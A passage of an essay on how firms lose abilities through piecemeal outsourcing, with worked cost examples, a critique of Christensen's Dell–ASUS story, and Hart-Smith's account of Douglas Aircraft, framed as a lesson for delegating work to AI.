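# How step-by-step outsourcing cost firms their own abilities, and what it suggests about delegating to AI

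## How a firm can lose an ability through steps that each save money

Outsourcing means buying from another firm something a firm used to make or do itself. Large companies outsource a great deal. Globerman and Vining (2004), in *The Outsourcing Decision*, name Nokia, IBM, Mattel and Boeing among the heavy users, and report that the computer maker Sun Microsystems bought about three quarters of its components from outside suppliers. A firm can reach that level one part or task at a time, and each decision can look sensible to the manager who makes it. Can a series of sensible-looking delegations still leave the delegator unable to do the work, judge it, or take it back?

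People who study manufacturing have argued over this for decades. The question now also applies to delegating work to machines, since companies are handing some of it to accounting software and to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Practitioners and academics disagree about what "outsourcing" covers, as Mol notes in *Outsourcing*. This section uses the narrow sense, in which the firm once did the work itself, because a firm that has always bought its screws has no screw-making ability to lose. A firm is hollowed out when it outsources the work that maintained an ability and can then no longer design, integrate or judge its own product. A standard reference for this idea is *Outsourcing and industrial decline* (Hamel, Bettis and Bradley, 1992), which Zirpoli and Becker cite in *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* for the thesis that outsourcing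 can hollow out a corporation and erode its internal capabilities.

Gould (1997), in *Incompetence and outsourcing*, argued that many firms had destroyed the basis of their competitive advantage by outsourcing, increment by increment, the activities that sustained their competence. Gould also distinguished a firm's brand share (what it sells under its own name) from its manufacturing share (what it makes itself). Brand share can hold steady while manufacturing share falls toward zero, and sales figures would not show the decline. An article in Harvard Business Review likewise complained that too many managers make outsourcing decisions piecemeal, based on incremental cost improvements, and said that 6% of companies that outsource were satisfied with the practice. That figure doesn't show that the other companies lost abilities, since a firm can be unhappy with a supplier it could easily replace.

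The opposing case, for specialisation, is strong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategic Outsourcing* advises managers to concentrate on a few "core competencies", activities in which the firm can be pre-eminent, and to outsource other work for which it has neither a critical strategic need nor special skill. A firm that does this gets more from its own money and attention, and builds barriers against competitors in its chosen field. It also benefits from suppliers' investments and expertise that it could never afford to duplicate, and carries less risk when technology or fashion changes. The article's chief example is Nike, which left all its shoe production to contract manufacturers (firms that make, and sometimes design, products sold under another firm's brand). Nike made only key technical components of its "Nike Air" system and concentrated on research, marketing and distribution.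 It grew by a compounded 20% a year through most of a decade. One successful firm is weak evidence of how often the strategy works, but it shows that outsourcing nearly all production need not ruin a company.

Doing everything in-house also has drawbacks. In *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, Fine and Whitney (1996) list several: it ties up capital, requires managers to master a range of unrelated activities, and lets internal suppliers grow complacent because they face no competition. A technology that a firm acquires because it is critical today may also be obsolete in a few years.

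Both camps advise a firm to keep some of its abilities. They disagree about whether it can know in advance which ones it will need, and whether the abilities it keeps can survive without the work it outsources.

### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

A firm that buys most of its parts becomes an integrator, which combines suppliers' parts into a working product and answers for the result. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that product development requires. Component knowledge is knowing how one part works and how to design it. Architectural knowledge is knowing how the parts affect one another and the performance of the whole. Henderson and Clark use the example of a room fan. An engineer may know everything about electric motors and still not know how a smaller housing will change the relation between motor size, blade dimensions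 and the amount of air the fan can move.

A firm can understand a product's components but lack the architectural knowledge of how to fit them together in a new way. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA was skilled in every technology the radio used, from transistors to speakers, but saw little reason to pursue the product. Sony did pursue it, using technology licensed from RCA, and RCA then had great difficulty matching Sony's radios. Henderson and Clark argue that this happens because architectural knowledge in an established firm becomes embedded in routines and channels of communication, where people seldom examine it and have trouble noticing that it is out of date.

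Outsourcing raises the reverse problem of whether a firm can keep its architectural knowledge after losing its component knowledge. In the early 1990s Hewlett-Packard had outside firms design the motor, disks, heads and chips of a very small disk drive, the Kittyhawk, and had Citizen Watch of Japan manufacture it. Fine and Whitney asked people inside and outside HP what would stop Citizen from gathering the same suppliers and entering the business itself. Insiders mostly answered that HP could predict the price and performance the market would demand two years ahead and turn that into engineering specifications. HP felt safe because it kept its knowledge of the system, though it depended on others for knowledge of the components. Fine and Whitney left open which skills HP could safely lose.

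Zirpoli and Becker are more worried. They read the research as suggesting that a firm that understands its components less well may also lose some of its understanding of how they combine. How much this matters depends on the product. Fine and Whitney contrast a home stereo with an aeroplane. The stereo is modular, with standard connections that let a buyer combine one maker's speakers with another's CD player. The aeroplane is integral, so nobody can buy a wing from one supplier and an engine from another off the shelf and expect the result to fly. Ignorance of the parts would therefore be more dangerous for a firm that integrates aircraft than for one that integrates stereos.

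### Two ways of depending on a supplier

Two firms can buy the same part from the same supplier but differ in how much they know about it. Fine and Whitney's example is the half shaft, which connects the transmission to a wheel in a front-wheel-drive car. A large American carmaker made half shafts for itself and for American and Japanese competitors. Its American customer gave it basic requirements such as torque and mechanical interfaces, while its Japanese customer also gave it a detailed set of tests that the design had to pass. When a design failed, the Japanese engineers steered the supplier toward an answer they already knew, because they made similar shafts themselves.

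The two firms' invoices would look the same, but the firms depended on the supplier for different things. The Japanese firm depended on it for capacity and still knew how to do the work, while the American firm depended on it for knowledge it did not have.

Fine and Whitney set out a ladder of skills between the extremes. A buyer at the bottom can find qualified bidders, write a competent specification, evaluate bids and verify that the item meets the specification. With more knowledge, it can improve a bid, help the supplier with technical and then operational problems, and improve the item after receiving it. At the top, it can make the item in-house. Every buyer needs the skills at the bottom. Fine and Whitney raise but don't settle the hard question of how many of the higher skills a firm must keep to continue doing the bottom ones well. They describe their views as somewhat speculative,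 an attempt to put order into many anecdotes.

### Why the ability fades, and why nobody notices

Learning by doing is skill that people gain and keep only by carrying out the work. Zirpoli and Becker give the example of combining components into a car that does not vibrate at high speed, which takes knowledge that no supplier's drawing contains. A firm that outsources a task therefore loses the chance to learn from it. In *Organising new product development*, Becker and Zirpoli argue that because carmaker and supplier each learn from what they do, their original differences deepen and their knowledge becomes harder to combine over time. They write that this hollowing out can offset the short-term cost advantage in the medium and long run.

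Outsourcing can also weaken a firm's ability to use other people's knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argued that the ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They start from individual learners, citing an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Firms build up absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, so outsourcing either can reduce it without anyone having decided to.

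In a fast-moving field the process can become nearly irreversible, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. A firm that has stopped investing may not grasp the significance of new developments, so it sees no reason to invest again. If it does decide to invest, it must pay more to catch up, since new learning builds on old. Hiring experts or buying another company helps only in part, because much of what the newcomers need to know is specific to the firm and not written down. Cohen and Levinthal also point out that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to value it properly. Managers deciding whether to give up their last engineers in a field may have nobody else who could tell them what the group is worth.

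Even a firm that keeps all its old work in-house may lose the ability to learn new things. Cohen and Levinthal warn that as a firm gets better at its existing activities, it may lose the diversity of background that such learning requires.

The usual methods of deciding what to outsource take little account of these effects. Transaction-cost economics, the standard academic analysis, compares the costs and hazards of using a supplier with those of doing the work in-house. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How a Firm's Capabilities Affect Boundary Decisions* accepts that this analysis seems to work but says that firms' capabilities play very little role in it. The Systems Thinker's *Are Your Decisions Today Creating Your Future Competitors?* finds few sources that consider the time delays and feedback caused by relying on a vendor.

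### An invented example of delayed cost

Suppose a firm performs ten tasks and can outsource any of them. Each task it outsources saves 10 a year, starting immediately. But the firm also loses the knowledge it had from doing the work, and once it has outsourced *k* tasks, the missing knowledge adds *k*² a year to the cost of later redesigns.

The numbers are invented, but there is a reason for the square. Suppose each lost task adds 1 to the loss, for the component knowledge that went with it, and each pair of lost tasks adds 2 more, because nobody in the firm now understands how those two affect each other. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the total loss is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1) = *k*². The true net gain is then 10*k* − *k*².

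| Tasks outsourced | Immediate saving | Later redesign cost | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The firm gains most by outsourcing five tasks. The fifth task saves 10 and adds 9 to the later cost, while the sixth saves 10 and adds 11. A firm that counts only the immediate saving sees the same 10 at every step, so it outsources all ten tasks. It resembles the self-torturer in a philosophical puzzle, who accepts one payment after another for increases in pain too small to feel. After the tenth task, the firm is exactly as well off financially as if it had outsourced nothing, but it can no longer do any of the work.

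A firm that tracks its actual results may still outsource too much, because the costs can arrive late. Suppose the firm outsources one task a year and the redesign cost follows five years later. In year six, when it takes its first harmful step, it is saving 60 and paying 1. In year ten it is saving 100 and paying 25, so outsourcing still looks like a success. The full cost of 100 arrives in year fifteen, five years after the last decision. Ordinary accounting can speed up the outsourcing, since spreading fixed overheads over fewer in-house tasks makes each one look more expensive.

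The conclusion depends on how the later cost grows as the firm outsources more tasks. If each lost task added a flat 5 a year, regardless of which others were lost, outsourcing all ten would be correct and gain the firm 50. This may well be true of a firm whose parts interact little, and the case for specialisation applies there. But the example understates the risk by assuming that the firm could go from ten outsourced tasks back to five at no cost, which lockout would prevent.

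Murray, Kotabe and colleagues found in *The Limit to Outsourcing* that more outsourcing improved firms' market performance up to a point, then worsened it. Lost knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could other factors, such as the growing difficulty of coordinating many suppliers.

### What a case must show

Some firms that outsource will decline for unrelated reasons, so a case counts as hollowing out only if it meets four conditions: the firm handed over the work in successive steps, each step brought a gain that managers could see at the time, the firm lost an ability, and the harm it suffered can be traced to that loss.

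A case fits this pattern only if the firm lost the ability through successive steps that each brought a visible gain. This excludes a single ruinous contract, and also a sale of factories that managers knew to be costly and made only to stay solvent. Good evidence of a lost ability would be that the firm's engineers can no longer write proper specifications or catch supplier errors, or that the firm tried to bring the work back and failed. Low in-house production doesn't prove the loss, as the Japanese buyer of half shafts shows.

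The harm from outsourcing is usually hard to trace, as American consumer electronics shows. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, American firms gave up transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions, then colour televisions to Japanese competitors. According to Fine and Whitney, this began when American firms outsourced circuit board assembly to Japan after the Second World War. The Japanese firms went on to design components and then whole products, until they displaced the American firms that had been their customers.

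Yet Henderson and Clark explain RCA's defeat in radios without reference to outsourcing. They say RCA had the technology but misjudged a new way of putting it together. In a study of how the country lost the industry, the Economic Policy Institute (1989), an American research organisation, called offshore production a symptom, not a cause. To decide between these accounts, it would help to know whether American firms that kept their circuit-board work fared better, or whether particular products failed because their designers no longer knew how to build them.

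## Dell, ASUS and the Taiwanese computer makers

Personal computers are a more famous and better-documented case than radios or televisions. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor known for his work on why successful companies fail, described how the American computer maker Dell outsourced one task after another to ASUS, a Taiwanese supplier, until ASUS could sell computers without Dell. He told the story in two co-written books, *The Innovator's Prescription* (2009) and *How Will You Measure Your Life?* (2012). Much of it doesn't match the companies' history, although it has everything the idea of hollowing out requires: successive steps, a visible gain at each one, a lost ability and harm at the end.

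### The story as Christensen told it

ASUS started by making simple circuit boards for Dell. It did this well and offered to make the motherboard, the main board to which every other part of a computer connects, and then to assemble the whole machine. Anjoran's *How To Cooperate With Your Chinese Supplier, Part 7* reproduces the sales pitch from Christensen's book. ASUS argued that assembly wasn't what made Dell successful, and that it could take the remaining factories off Dell's balance sheet and "do it all for 20 percent less". Dell accepted. It then outsourced the management of its supply chain, and later the design of its computers, until it had given ASUS "everything except its brand". In 2005 ASUS announced its own brand.

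Christensen called this a "Greek-tragedy tale". In it, the managers at both companies do what business schools had taught them to do, and none of them is stupid. According to a reader's notes titled *Ch 7. Sailing Your Kids on Theseus's Ship*, the later version comes from a chapter partly about raising children, which uses Dell as a parallel for parents.

Each step improves Dell's return on net assets, which is roughly profit divided by the money tied up in the business. Suppose a company earns 10 on assets of 100, a return of 10%. If it sells factories worth 60 to its supplier and still earns 10, its return rises to 25%. Christensen distrusted ratios of this kind. He told Comer, in *Clayton Christensen on the Future of Pharma*, that investors could raise the internal rate of return, another such ratio, by choosing projects that pay off quickly.

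The passage Anjoran reproduces offers little evidence. It contains one date and no named manager, contract or sales volume. The 20% figure also refers to different things. In *The Innovator's Prescription* it is first the saving on motherboards, and later the discount at which ASUS offers finished computers to retailers such as Best Buy. In the other book it is the saving on assembly. Because the same round number is used for all three, it seems more like a teaching example than a record of negotiations.

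Christensen also changed his example. In a speech in April 2006, the year after ASUS had supposedly launched its brand, his example of a fatal outsourcing decision was IBM, which had bought the most important parts of its first PC from other companies (Gibson, *The Uncertainty of Outsourcing*, 2006). By 2011 he was telling audiences about Dell and ASUS (Disruptor League, *Clayton Christensen*, 2011). Others have since made the ending more dramatic. In Reuters Events' *Rethinking Pharma Part 3*, the outsourcing nearly puts Dell out of business.

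Christensen applied the same lesson to drug companies, warning in PharmaVOICE (2009) that outsourcing could kill them. The reasoning he gave Comer does not depend on Dell. Drug companies used to treat a clinical trial as a final exam, which a drug passed if enough patients responded. But if only 20% of patients respond, they may have a different disease from the others, and then running the trial is part of discovering the drug. A company that outsourced its trials as routine testing would have given up an ability that later became critical. Pharmaceutical Executive's *When gurus get it wrong* disputed the advice. The argument is plausible, but it describes what could happen, whereas Dell was supposed to be the case where it had happened.

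### Where ASUS got its skills

The most detailed history to check the story against is *Taiwan's PC Industry, 1976–2010*, by the business scholars Yu and Shih (2014). They conducted 68 interviews between 2008 and 2010 and drew on the Asian business press and books about the companies, including one that circulated only inside ASUS. All the interviews cited in their notes are with managers at suppliers, so they know more about what happened in Taiwan than inside Dell.

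Four engineers from the Taiwanese computer company Acer founded ASUS in 1989 to make motherboards for high-end PCs. When Intel announced its 486 processor, they designed a board for it without the chip, using only the technical data Intel had released. They took the board to Intel's office in Taiwan, where it worked extremely well, and then helped Intel debug its own design. Orders flooded in within a month. ASUS later assigned 10% of its staff to research and development, the highest share in the industry. It also wrote its own BIOS, the software that runs when a PC is switched on, which most motherboard makers bought from others.

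According to Christensen, ASUS succeeded by applying "everything it had learned from Dell". But Yu and Shih say ASUS was already a technical leader in motherboards through its own engineering and a close partnership with Intel.

The date of Christensen's "announcement" is also wrong. ASUS began selling laptops under its own name in 1997, eight years earlier, and the Russian space agency chose two of them for the Mir space station in 1998. Yu and Shih name Compal, Quanta and Acer as Dell suppliers but never mention ASUS building computers for Dell. Dell also didn't depend on ASUS for motherboards in the mid-1990s. It bought boards for the new Pentium processor directly from Intel, as did HP and Gateway.

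ASUS probably did some work for Dell. TechPowerUp's *Asustek forced to spinoff its notebook brand* (2007) listed Dell among the brands that ordered hardware from companies like ASUS, and reported that Dell was making demands of ASUS as ASUS's own notebooks became successful. Datamation's *The most hated company in the PC industry* reported that ASUS motherboards were in Apple laptops, some HP machines and computers from Alienware, which Dell had bought in 2006. This is much less than running Dell's assembly, supply chain and design. Dell also can't have handed all its assembly to ASUS by 2005, because it still had factories in the late 2000s, when an analyst quoted in *Michael Dell, Meet Jørgen Vig Knudstorp* said the company had been trying to get rid of them for some time.

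### How laptop design moved to Taiwan

The story is more accurate as a description of American computer brands and their Taiwanese suppliers in general. These suppliers began as original equipment manufacturers, building computers to the brand's drawings. The brand also provided detailed specifications and the exact components to use. Over time the leading suppliers became original design manufacturers, which also designed the laptop and bought the components. The brand then concentrated on marketing and on measuring the quality of what it received. Like the American buyer of half shafts, the brands were coming to depend on their suppliers for knowledge.

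They were giving up a difficult kind of design. A laptop's weight, battery life and stability depended as much on its layout as on its individual parts. Fitting everything into a small case while controlling heat and electromagnetic interference took architectural knowledge.

Christensen was right that knowledge flowed from brand to supplier. Dell, for example, sent consultants to work with Compal for more than 18 months. But some suppliers already knew a good deal. The founders of Quanta and Inventec, and Compal's parent company, came from Taiwan's pocket calculator industry, which made 60 million calculators in 1987. They had learned there to squeeze many components into a small space.

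Taiwanese companies' share of the world laptop market rose from 40% in 1998 to 72% in 2004 and 91% in 2009, as American brands handed over more of the work. In 1999 HP was about to close its laptop division, but instead outsourced the whole operation to several Taiwanese firms, from assembly and software installation to testing, packaging and delivery to customers. In 2002 IBM announced that it would stop manufacturing laptops. Dell spent very little on mechanical and electronic research and relied on suppliers to design its next models. Yu and Shih conclude that such companies "hollowed out" and kept very little unique understanding of the technology in their products.

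That conclusion gives Christensen less support than it seems to. Yu and Shih cite two works for the claim that outsourcing hollowed out HP and Dell: Christensen's own earlier book, *The Innovator's Solution*, and a work Shih co-wrote. They describe no occasion on which Dell or HP wrote a bad specification because its engineers had forgotten how laptops work, or tried to take design back and failed. HP also didn't outsource gradually, but gave up a whole division at once when the alternative was to close it.

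Dell, by contrast, may not have had much of this ability to lose. Its strength was speed. *Beating the Clock* (Curry and Kenney, 1999) describes an industry in which products went out of date so quickly that Dell spoke of "velocity". It reports that hardware assembly took about 10 minutes of Dell's four-hour process. A company like that could outsource assembly and keep most of what made it successful. American brands also kept some design work. Concept design and product planning stayed mostly in the United States and Japan, while detailed engineering moved to Taiwan.

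### Why most suppliers never became rivals

Most suppliers never replaced the brands, even though they had taken over the engineering and the brands understood little of their own products. Contract manufacturers' net margins fell from more than 15% in the mid-1990s to between −0.9% and 3.7% by 2010. Yu and Shih attribute this to the brands' bargaining power, which grew as their technical knowledge shrank.

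Standard parts were much of the reason. In 1995 Intel introduced ATX, which set standard dimensions so that motherboards, cases and power supplies were interchangeable. Other standards fixed how components connected, and Windows running on Intel chips made one PC work much like another. These standards made the PC more like Fine and Whitney's home stereo than their aeroplane. A clever proprietary design now gave a supplier little advantage over its competitors, and a brand could switch factories cheaply.

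The brands used this power systematically. Economists at HP's research laboratory helped design online auctions in which suppliers bid against one another for two or three hours, often with extra rounds at the end. HP usually wasn't bound by the result and could treat the lowest bid as the starting point for more bargaining. In 2003 ASUS refused to fill all the orders from an earlier round of bidding, reportedly because each motherboard was priced $7 to $10 below the average cost of making one.

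Brands also switched suppliers regularly, which created spare capacity. Suppose a brand needs 5 million laptops a year and gives the whole order to one supplier, which builds a factory for it. Two years later the brand moves the order to another supplier, which builds a second factory. The two factories can make 10 million laptops a year, twice what the brand needs, and the owner of the idle one will accept nearly any price that covers the cost of running it. The brand can get this low price without any engineering knowledge, as long as it has a choice of suppliers. A company choosing among rival AI models might have the same kind of choice.

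However, a buyer can get low prices and still depend on its suppliers. Sturgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Risks of Value Chain Modularity*, examined the danger that the electronics supply base would become concentrated and buyers would get locked in. A brand that could no longer design a laptop could replace Quanta with Compal, and use that threat to push prices down, yet still depend on the suppliers as a group for design knowledge.

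Suppliers that considered selling their own computers had to think about how their customers would react. Quanta, which became the world's largest laptop manufacturer, bought a Californian company called Q-lity in 1999 to sell laptops under that name. Managers elsewhere in Quanta advised Q-lity to keep a low profile. If it approached Best Buy or Amazon, HP and Dell might withhold orders, which could have put Quanta out of business. Q-lity soon left the United States for mainland China, where it sold only over the internet. Quanta closed the brand after eighteen months.

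Arima's experience shows that the fear was reasonable. It made laptops exclusively for Compaq, which ranked it the best laptop supplier in 2001 and 2002. Then HP merged with Compaq and Arima lost the contract, even though it hadn't challenged its customer. Its revenue fell by 45% within a year, and it eventually sold its laptop business to Flextronics of Singapore.

### How Acer and ASUS became rivals anyway

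Acer is a clearer example than ASUS of a supplier that became a rival, since it definitely made both desktops and laptops for Dell. It began in 1976 with eleven employees and $25,000. During the 1980s it built computers for American companies such as Unisys and Texas Instruments while also selling PCs under its own name. Contract work accounted for up to 40% of its output and helped it reach the scale needed to keep costs down. It built its brand first in Europe, where American computer makers were less attentive and smaller distributors were more willing to stock a Taiwanese product.

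Making computers for other companies while selling its own brand was expensive for Acer for a long time. The two businesses required different skills, and Acer's profit margins were much lower than those of the leading pure contract manufacturers. Its founder persisted because he expected profits to move away from manufacturing, toward research at one end of the business and sales and marketing at the other. He drew this as a "smiling curve", high at both ends and low in the middle, when there was little data to support it. A manager who approved only steps with an immediate gain would have dropped the brand. Acer gave up short-term profit to build an ability, the reverse of what Dell did in Christensen's account.

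Acer's customers saw the danger of training a competitor. Dell bought mainly low-end consumer models from Acer because the big brands worried that Acer might copy their most advanced designs, which they gave to Compal and Quanta instead. Their caution limited Acer's growth as a supplier. Acer's profit for the first nine months of 2001 fell by 90% from a year earlier, to $18 million, and in 2002 it moved its contract manufacturing into a separate company, Wistron.

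Wistron still made most of Acer's computers, but Acer could now buy from others too. Although Acer depended on its suppliers for capacity, Yu and Shih suggest that it could press them on cost even harder than other brands did, because it had done the manufacturing itself and knew what was involved. Acer's experience is some of the best evidence in the industry that knowing how to do the work still helps a firm after it has outsourced it, although nobody knows how long such knowledge lasts without practice.

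ASUS went through the same conflict a few years later. From 2005 to 2006, the number of laptops it shipped under its own name rose from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, while the number it made for other brands rose only from 2.3 million to 2.5 million. Sony and Apple, its two largest laptop customers, feared that ASUS would outsell them. Sony gave it only one model to make in 2006, and Apple announced that it would end the partnership by 2007. In July 2007 ASUS announced that it would move its contract manufacturing into a subsidiary, Pegatron, and it completed the separation in January 2008.

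By then ASUS was entering the American market in earnest with the Eee PC, a very small laptop that sold for as little as $299. Kawakami (2012), in *Innovating Global Value Chains*, treats netbooks like this as a disruptive innovation by Taiwanese firms, to which Intel and Microsoft had to respond. Best Buy and Amazon began to stock ASUS products for the first time. Christensen's ending is therefore partly right, since ASUS did get into Best Buy with a cheaper computer, and its manufacturing experience helped. But in his story ASUS sells the retailer an ordinary PC for 20% less, whereas the Eee PC was a new kind of product that departed from the standard laptop design. Acer soon overtook ASUS in netbooks, and by November 2009 it had 38% of the market to ASUS's 30%, according to Fortune's *The man behind the netbook craze* (2009).

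In 2010 Acer and ASUS ranked fourth and fifth in the world in laptop shipments. Yu and Shih regard them as arguably the only Taiwanese PC companies to have built successful global brands. Both started before a few American customers came to dominate the market, and Yu and Shih think later entrants had missed the chance. Few suppliers in this industry came to compete with their customers, because customers could punish a supplier that tried. Christensen's story, by contrast, suggests that a capable supplier will sooner or later become a competitor.

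### The brands that refused to outsource

Christensen's story also leaves out the companies that kept making their own computers. Most PC brands outside the United States resisted outsourcing, and Yu and Shih argue that this left them unable to match the Americans' costs. Olivetti in Italy, Groupe Bull in France, Siemens in Germany and ICL in Britain all left the business, as did several Japanese companies. The rankings that Yu and Shih reproduce show how positions changed. A dash means that the company was not among those listed for that year. The list has fourteen places in 1990 but only five in 2001 and 2003.

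| Company | 1990 | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 | Early 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HP | 11 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 (with Compaq) |
| IBM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Toshiba | 5 | – | – | – | 4 |
| NEC | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Olivetti | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| Groupe Bull | 7 | – | – | – | – |

Dell rose from twelfth place to first while it was supposedly giving away its business. The European companies disappeared from the list. The Japanese record is more mixed than Yu and Shih suggest. They count NEC among the companies that pulled out, but NEC was still fifth in early 2003, just behind Toshiba. They also give no figures comparing the costs of companies that outsourced with those of companies that didn't. The American firms had other advantages, such as Dell's skill in selling directly to customers, so the table can't show how much outsourcing contributed.

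Even so, it shows that the simple picture of delayed costs leaves out competition. The invented firm with ten tasks did best by outsourcing five of them, and it could stop there because it had no competitors. If a rival outsourced all ten and used the immediate savings to cut its prices, the more careful firm would have to survive until the rival's redesign costs arrived, which might take years. If it failed before then, it would lose its abilities anyway. Managers who foresee the long-term cost may therefore still decide to outsource.

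### What happened to Dell

Dell did run into trouble in the mid-2000s, but other factors explain it better than ASUS does. Fortune's *How Dell sunk and HP righted the ship* (2007) pointed to the shift from desktops to notebooks. Consumers overwhelmingly preferred to buy notebooks in shops, which favoured HP over Dell, whose strength was selling directly. The magazine also blamed Dell's revenue targets of $60 billion, set in 2002, and $80 billion, set in 2005, for encouraging bad decisions. Dell's revenue in its latest fiscal year at the time was $57 billion.

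HP took market share from Dell after outsourcing its entire laptop operation. If losing the ability to design and build laptops had caused Dell's decline, the same loss should have held HP back too. Dell may even have outsourced assembly too slowly. It was still trying to sell its plants when HP and others had already found that Asian manufacturers such as Foxconn could build huge volumes of PCs for retail stores for less than it cost to build them in-house.

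The evidence supports the first half of Christensen's story, although the main suppliers were different from the ones he described. American brands outsourced the manufacturing of their laptops and then much of the design, the savings helped them succeed, and two Taiwanese suppliers became important competitors. Nobody has shown that Dell suffered because it no longer knew how to make a computer.

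Dell still sells PCs and now also sells servers for AI. It is weak in the consumer business, which is the part Christensen was writing about. Thurrott's *Dell is Wrong About PCs, AI, and Consumers* notes that Dell sells few PCs to consumers, and that it dropped XPS, its one solid consumer brand, and brought it back a year later. This would fit Christensen's account of a company left with only its name, but it fits Fortune's account equally well, in which Dell was good at selling directly and its customers had started buying in shops.

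## Douglas Aircraft and the Boeing 787

Computer brands could switch factories because so many of their parts were standard. An aircraft maker has less freedom, since a fuselage designed for one airliner won't fit another. In February 2001 L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior engineer at Boeing, presented a paper, *Out-Sourced Profits*, at a company symposium. He argued that outsourcing had ruined Douglas Aircraft and warned that it could do the same to Boeing. The 787 Dreamliner, which Boeing began developing three years later, is a test of that warning because Boeing gave suppliers more of the detailed design than it had on earlier airliners.

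### Where the DC-10's profits went

Hart-Smith had joined Douglas in 1968, around the time of its merger with McDonnell Aircraft. Douglas had built its DC-8 jet almost entirely at Long Beach, California, with only the nose coming from Santa Monica. After the merger, it gave much of the work on the DC-10, a larger jet of the early 1970s, to subcontractors. According to Hart-Smith, the subcontractors made all the profits on the DC-10, while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns.

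A subcontractor with a well-written contract had a guaranteed margin. Douglas couldn't let it fail, because one missing part could stop the assembly line and leave Douglas owing penalties to every other supplier. Douglas therefore gave free technical help and often accepted extra costs, which it couldn't pass on because competition limited the price of the finished aircraft. Some suppliers also sold spare parts directly to airlines, which was lucrative because the airlines needed the parts to keep their aircraft flying and couldn't buy them elsewhere. When the company later sought partners to share the risk of a planned very large airliner, the MD-12, almost all the potential suppliers preferred to be ordinary subcontractors.

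These suppliers had more bargaining power than the laptop makers, because Douglas could not easily find another firm to take over a fuselage.

The contracts also affected later designs. Engineers could have made the MD-11, a longer version of the DC-10, by extending one or more of the existing fuselage sections. That would have meant renegotiating the contract with Convair, which had supplied the DC-10's fuselage, so the company inserted two short extra sections instead, and the fuselage had many more joints than it needed. Hart-Smith also took part in a cost-cutting study in which about 90% of the suggestions could have saved money if not for the one-off cost of making the change. Few of those costs would have mattered if the work had still been in-house. In both cases the engineers knew what they wanted to do, so the obstacle was the contracts rather than lost knowledge.

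Hart-Smith's account is valuable because he worked at Douglas, but he gives no profit figures for the company or its suppliers. Douglas had also run short of cash in 1966, before the DC-10, when it was still building the DC-8 largely by itself, and that crisis led to the merger. The DC-10 then had to share its market with a very similar jet from Lockheed. Outsourcing may have weakened Douglas, but it's hard to say that it caused the company's decline.

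### How overhead makes outsourcing look cheap

Outsourcing a part creates new work for the firm, which has to write a fuller specification, arrange transport, station inspectors at the supplier and deal with parts that don't fit. Hart-Smith complained that accountants added the costs of this work to overhead, the general costs that a firm spreads over its own production, instead of charging them to the outsourced part. This made the remaining in-house work look more expensive.

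Suppose a firm makes ten parts. Each costs 80 in labour and materials, and the firm has a fixed overhead of 400. The accountants divide the overhead equally among the parts, so they book each at 80 + 40 = 120, for a total of 1,200. A supplier offers to make any of the parts for 110, and supervising the supplier would cost 5 per part.

Outsourcing the part raises the firm's total cost by 35. It removes only the part's direct cost of 80, while the firm pays 110 to the supplier and 5 for supervision and still has its overhead of 400. A manager who compares 110 with 120 would expect a saving of 10.

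Outsourcing the second part then looks even more worthwhile. The accountants now spread an overhead of 405 over nine parts, or 45 each, so they book each part at 125. The apparent saving has grown to 15, although nothing about the part has changed.

| Parts outsourced | Booked cost of each remaining part | Apparent saving on the next part | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
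| 1 | 125 | 15 | 1,235 |
| 5 | 165 | 55 | 1,375 |
| 9 | 525 | 415 | 1,515 |
| 10 | – | – | 1,550 |

The last part still made in-house seems to cost nearly five times the supplier's price, because it carries all the overhead. Hart-Smith added that once only the sales department is left to carry the overhead, it will look too expensive as well, and the firm will outsource it.

Unlike in the earlier ten-task example, every step here loses money from the start, even if nobody in the firm forgets anything.

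The result depends on the overhead staying at 400. If outsourcing each part also let the firm close a workshop and save the part's full 40 share of overhead, total cost would fall by 5 at each step and reach 1,150 after ten. On these terms, outsourcing a part saves money only if it removes more than 35 of overhead. A firm can cut overhead over several years by selling buildings and reducing its staff, so the spiral is most dangerous when managers count on savings that the firm never makes. They can guard against it by estimating the whole company's costs if it makes the part and if it buys it, instead of comparing the supplier's price with the part's booked cost.

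### Fewer assets and nowhere to learn

Hart-Smith blamed much of the outsourcing on the pursuit of a higher return on net assets, the ratio that Dell improves at every step in Christensen's story. He thought a high ratio was desirable but dangerous to target directly. A firm with low sales and a large factory has a poor ratio, which correctly indicates a problem. The firm could find new products for the factory to make, or sell the factory. Either can improve the ratio, but selling leaves the firm permanently smaller. A firm whose machines are all obsolete may have an excellent ratio because the machines are worth so little.

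Selling a machine to a supplier also doesn't remove the need for it. The supplier has to earn a return on the machine and includes this in its price. Hart-Smith concluded that the ratio is meaningful only when calculated across everyone involved in making a product, or for a firm that outsources nothing.

He was also concerned about the amount of profit, since an aircraft maker needs cash to develop its next aircraft. He asked whether a 5% profit on 25% of the work wasn't better than a 15% profit on 2% of it. On an aircraft worth $100 million, the first comes to $1.25 million and the second to $300,000. Airframe makers already bought engines and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) from specialists, and these typically made up about half the cost of a large aircraft. That left only limited other work to outsource.

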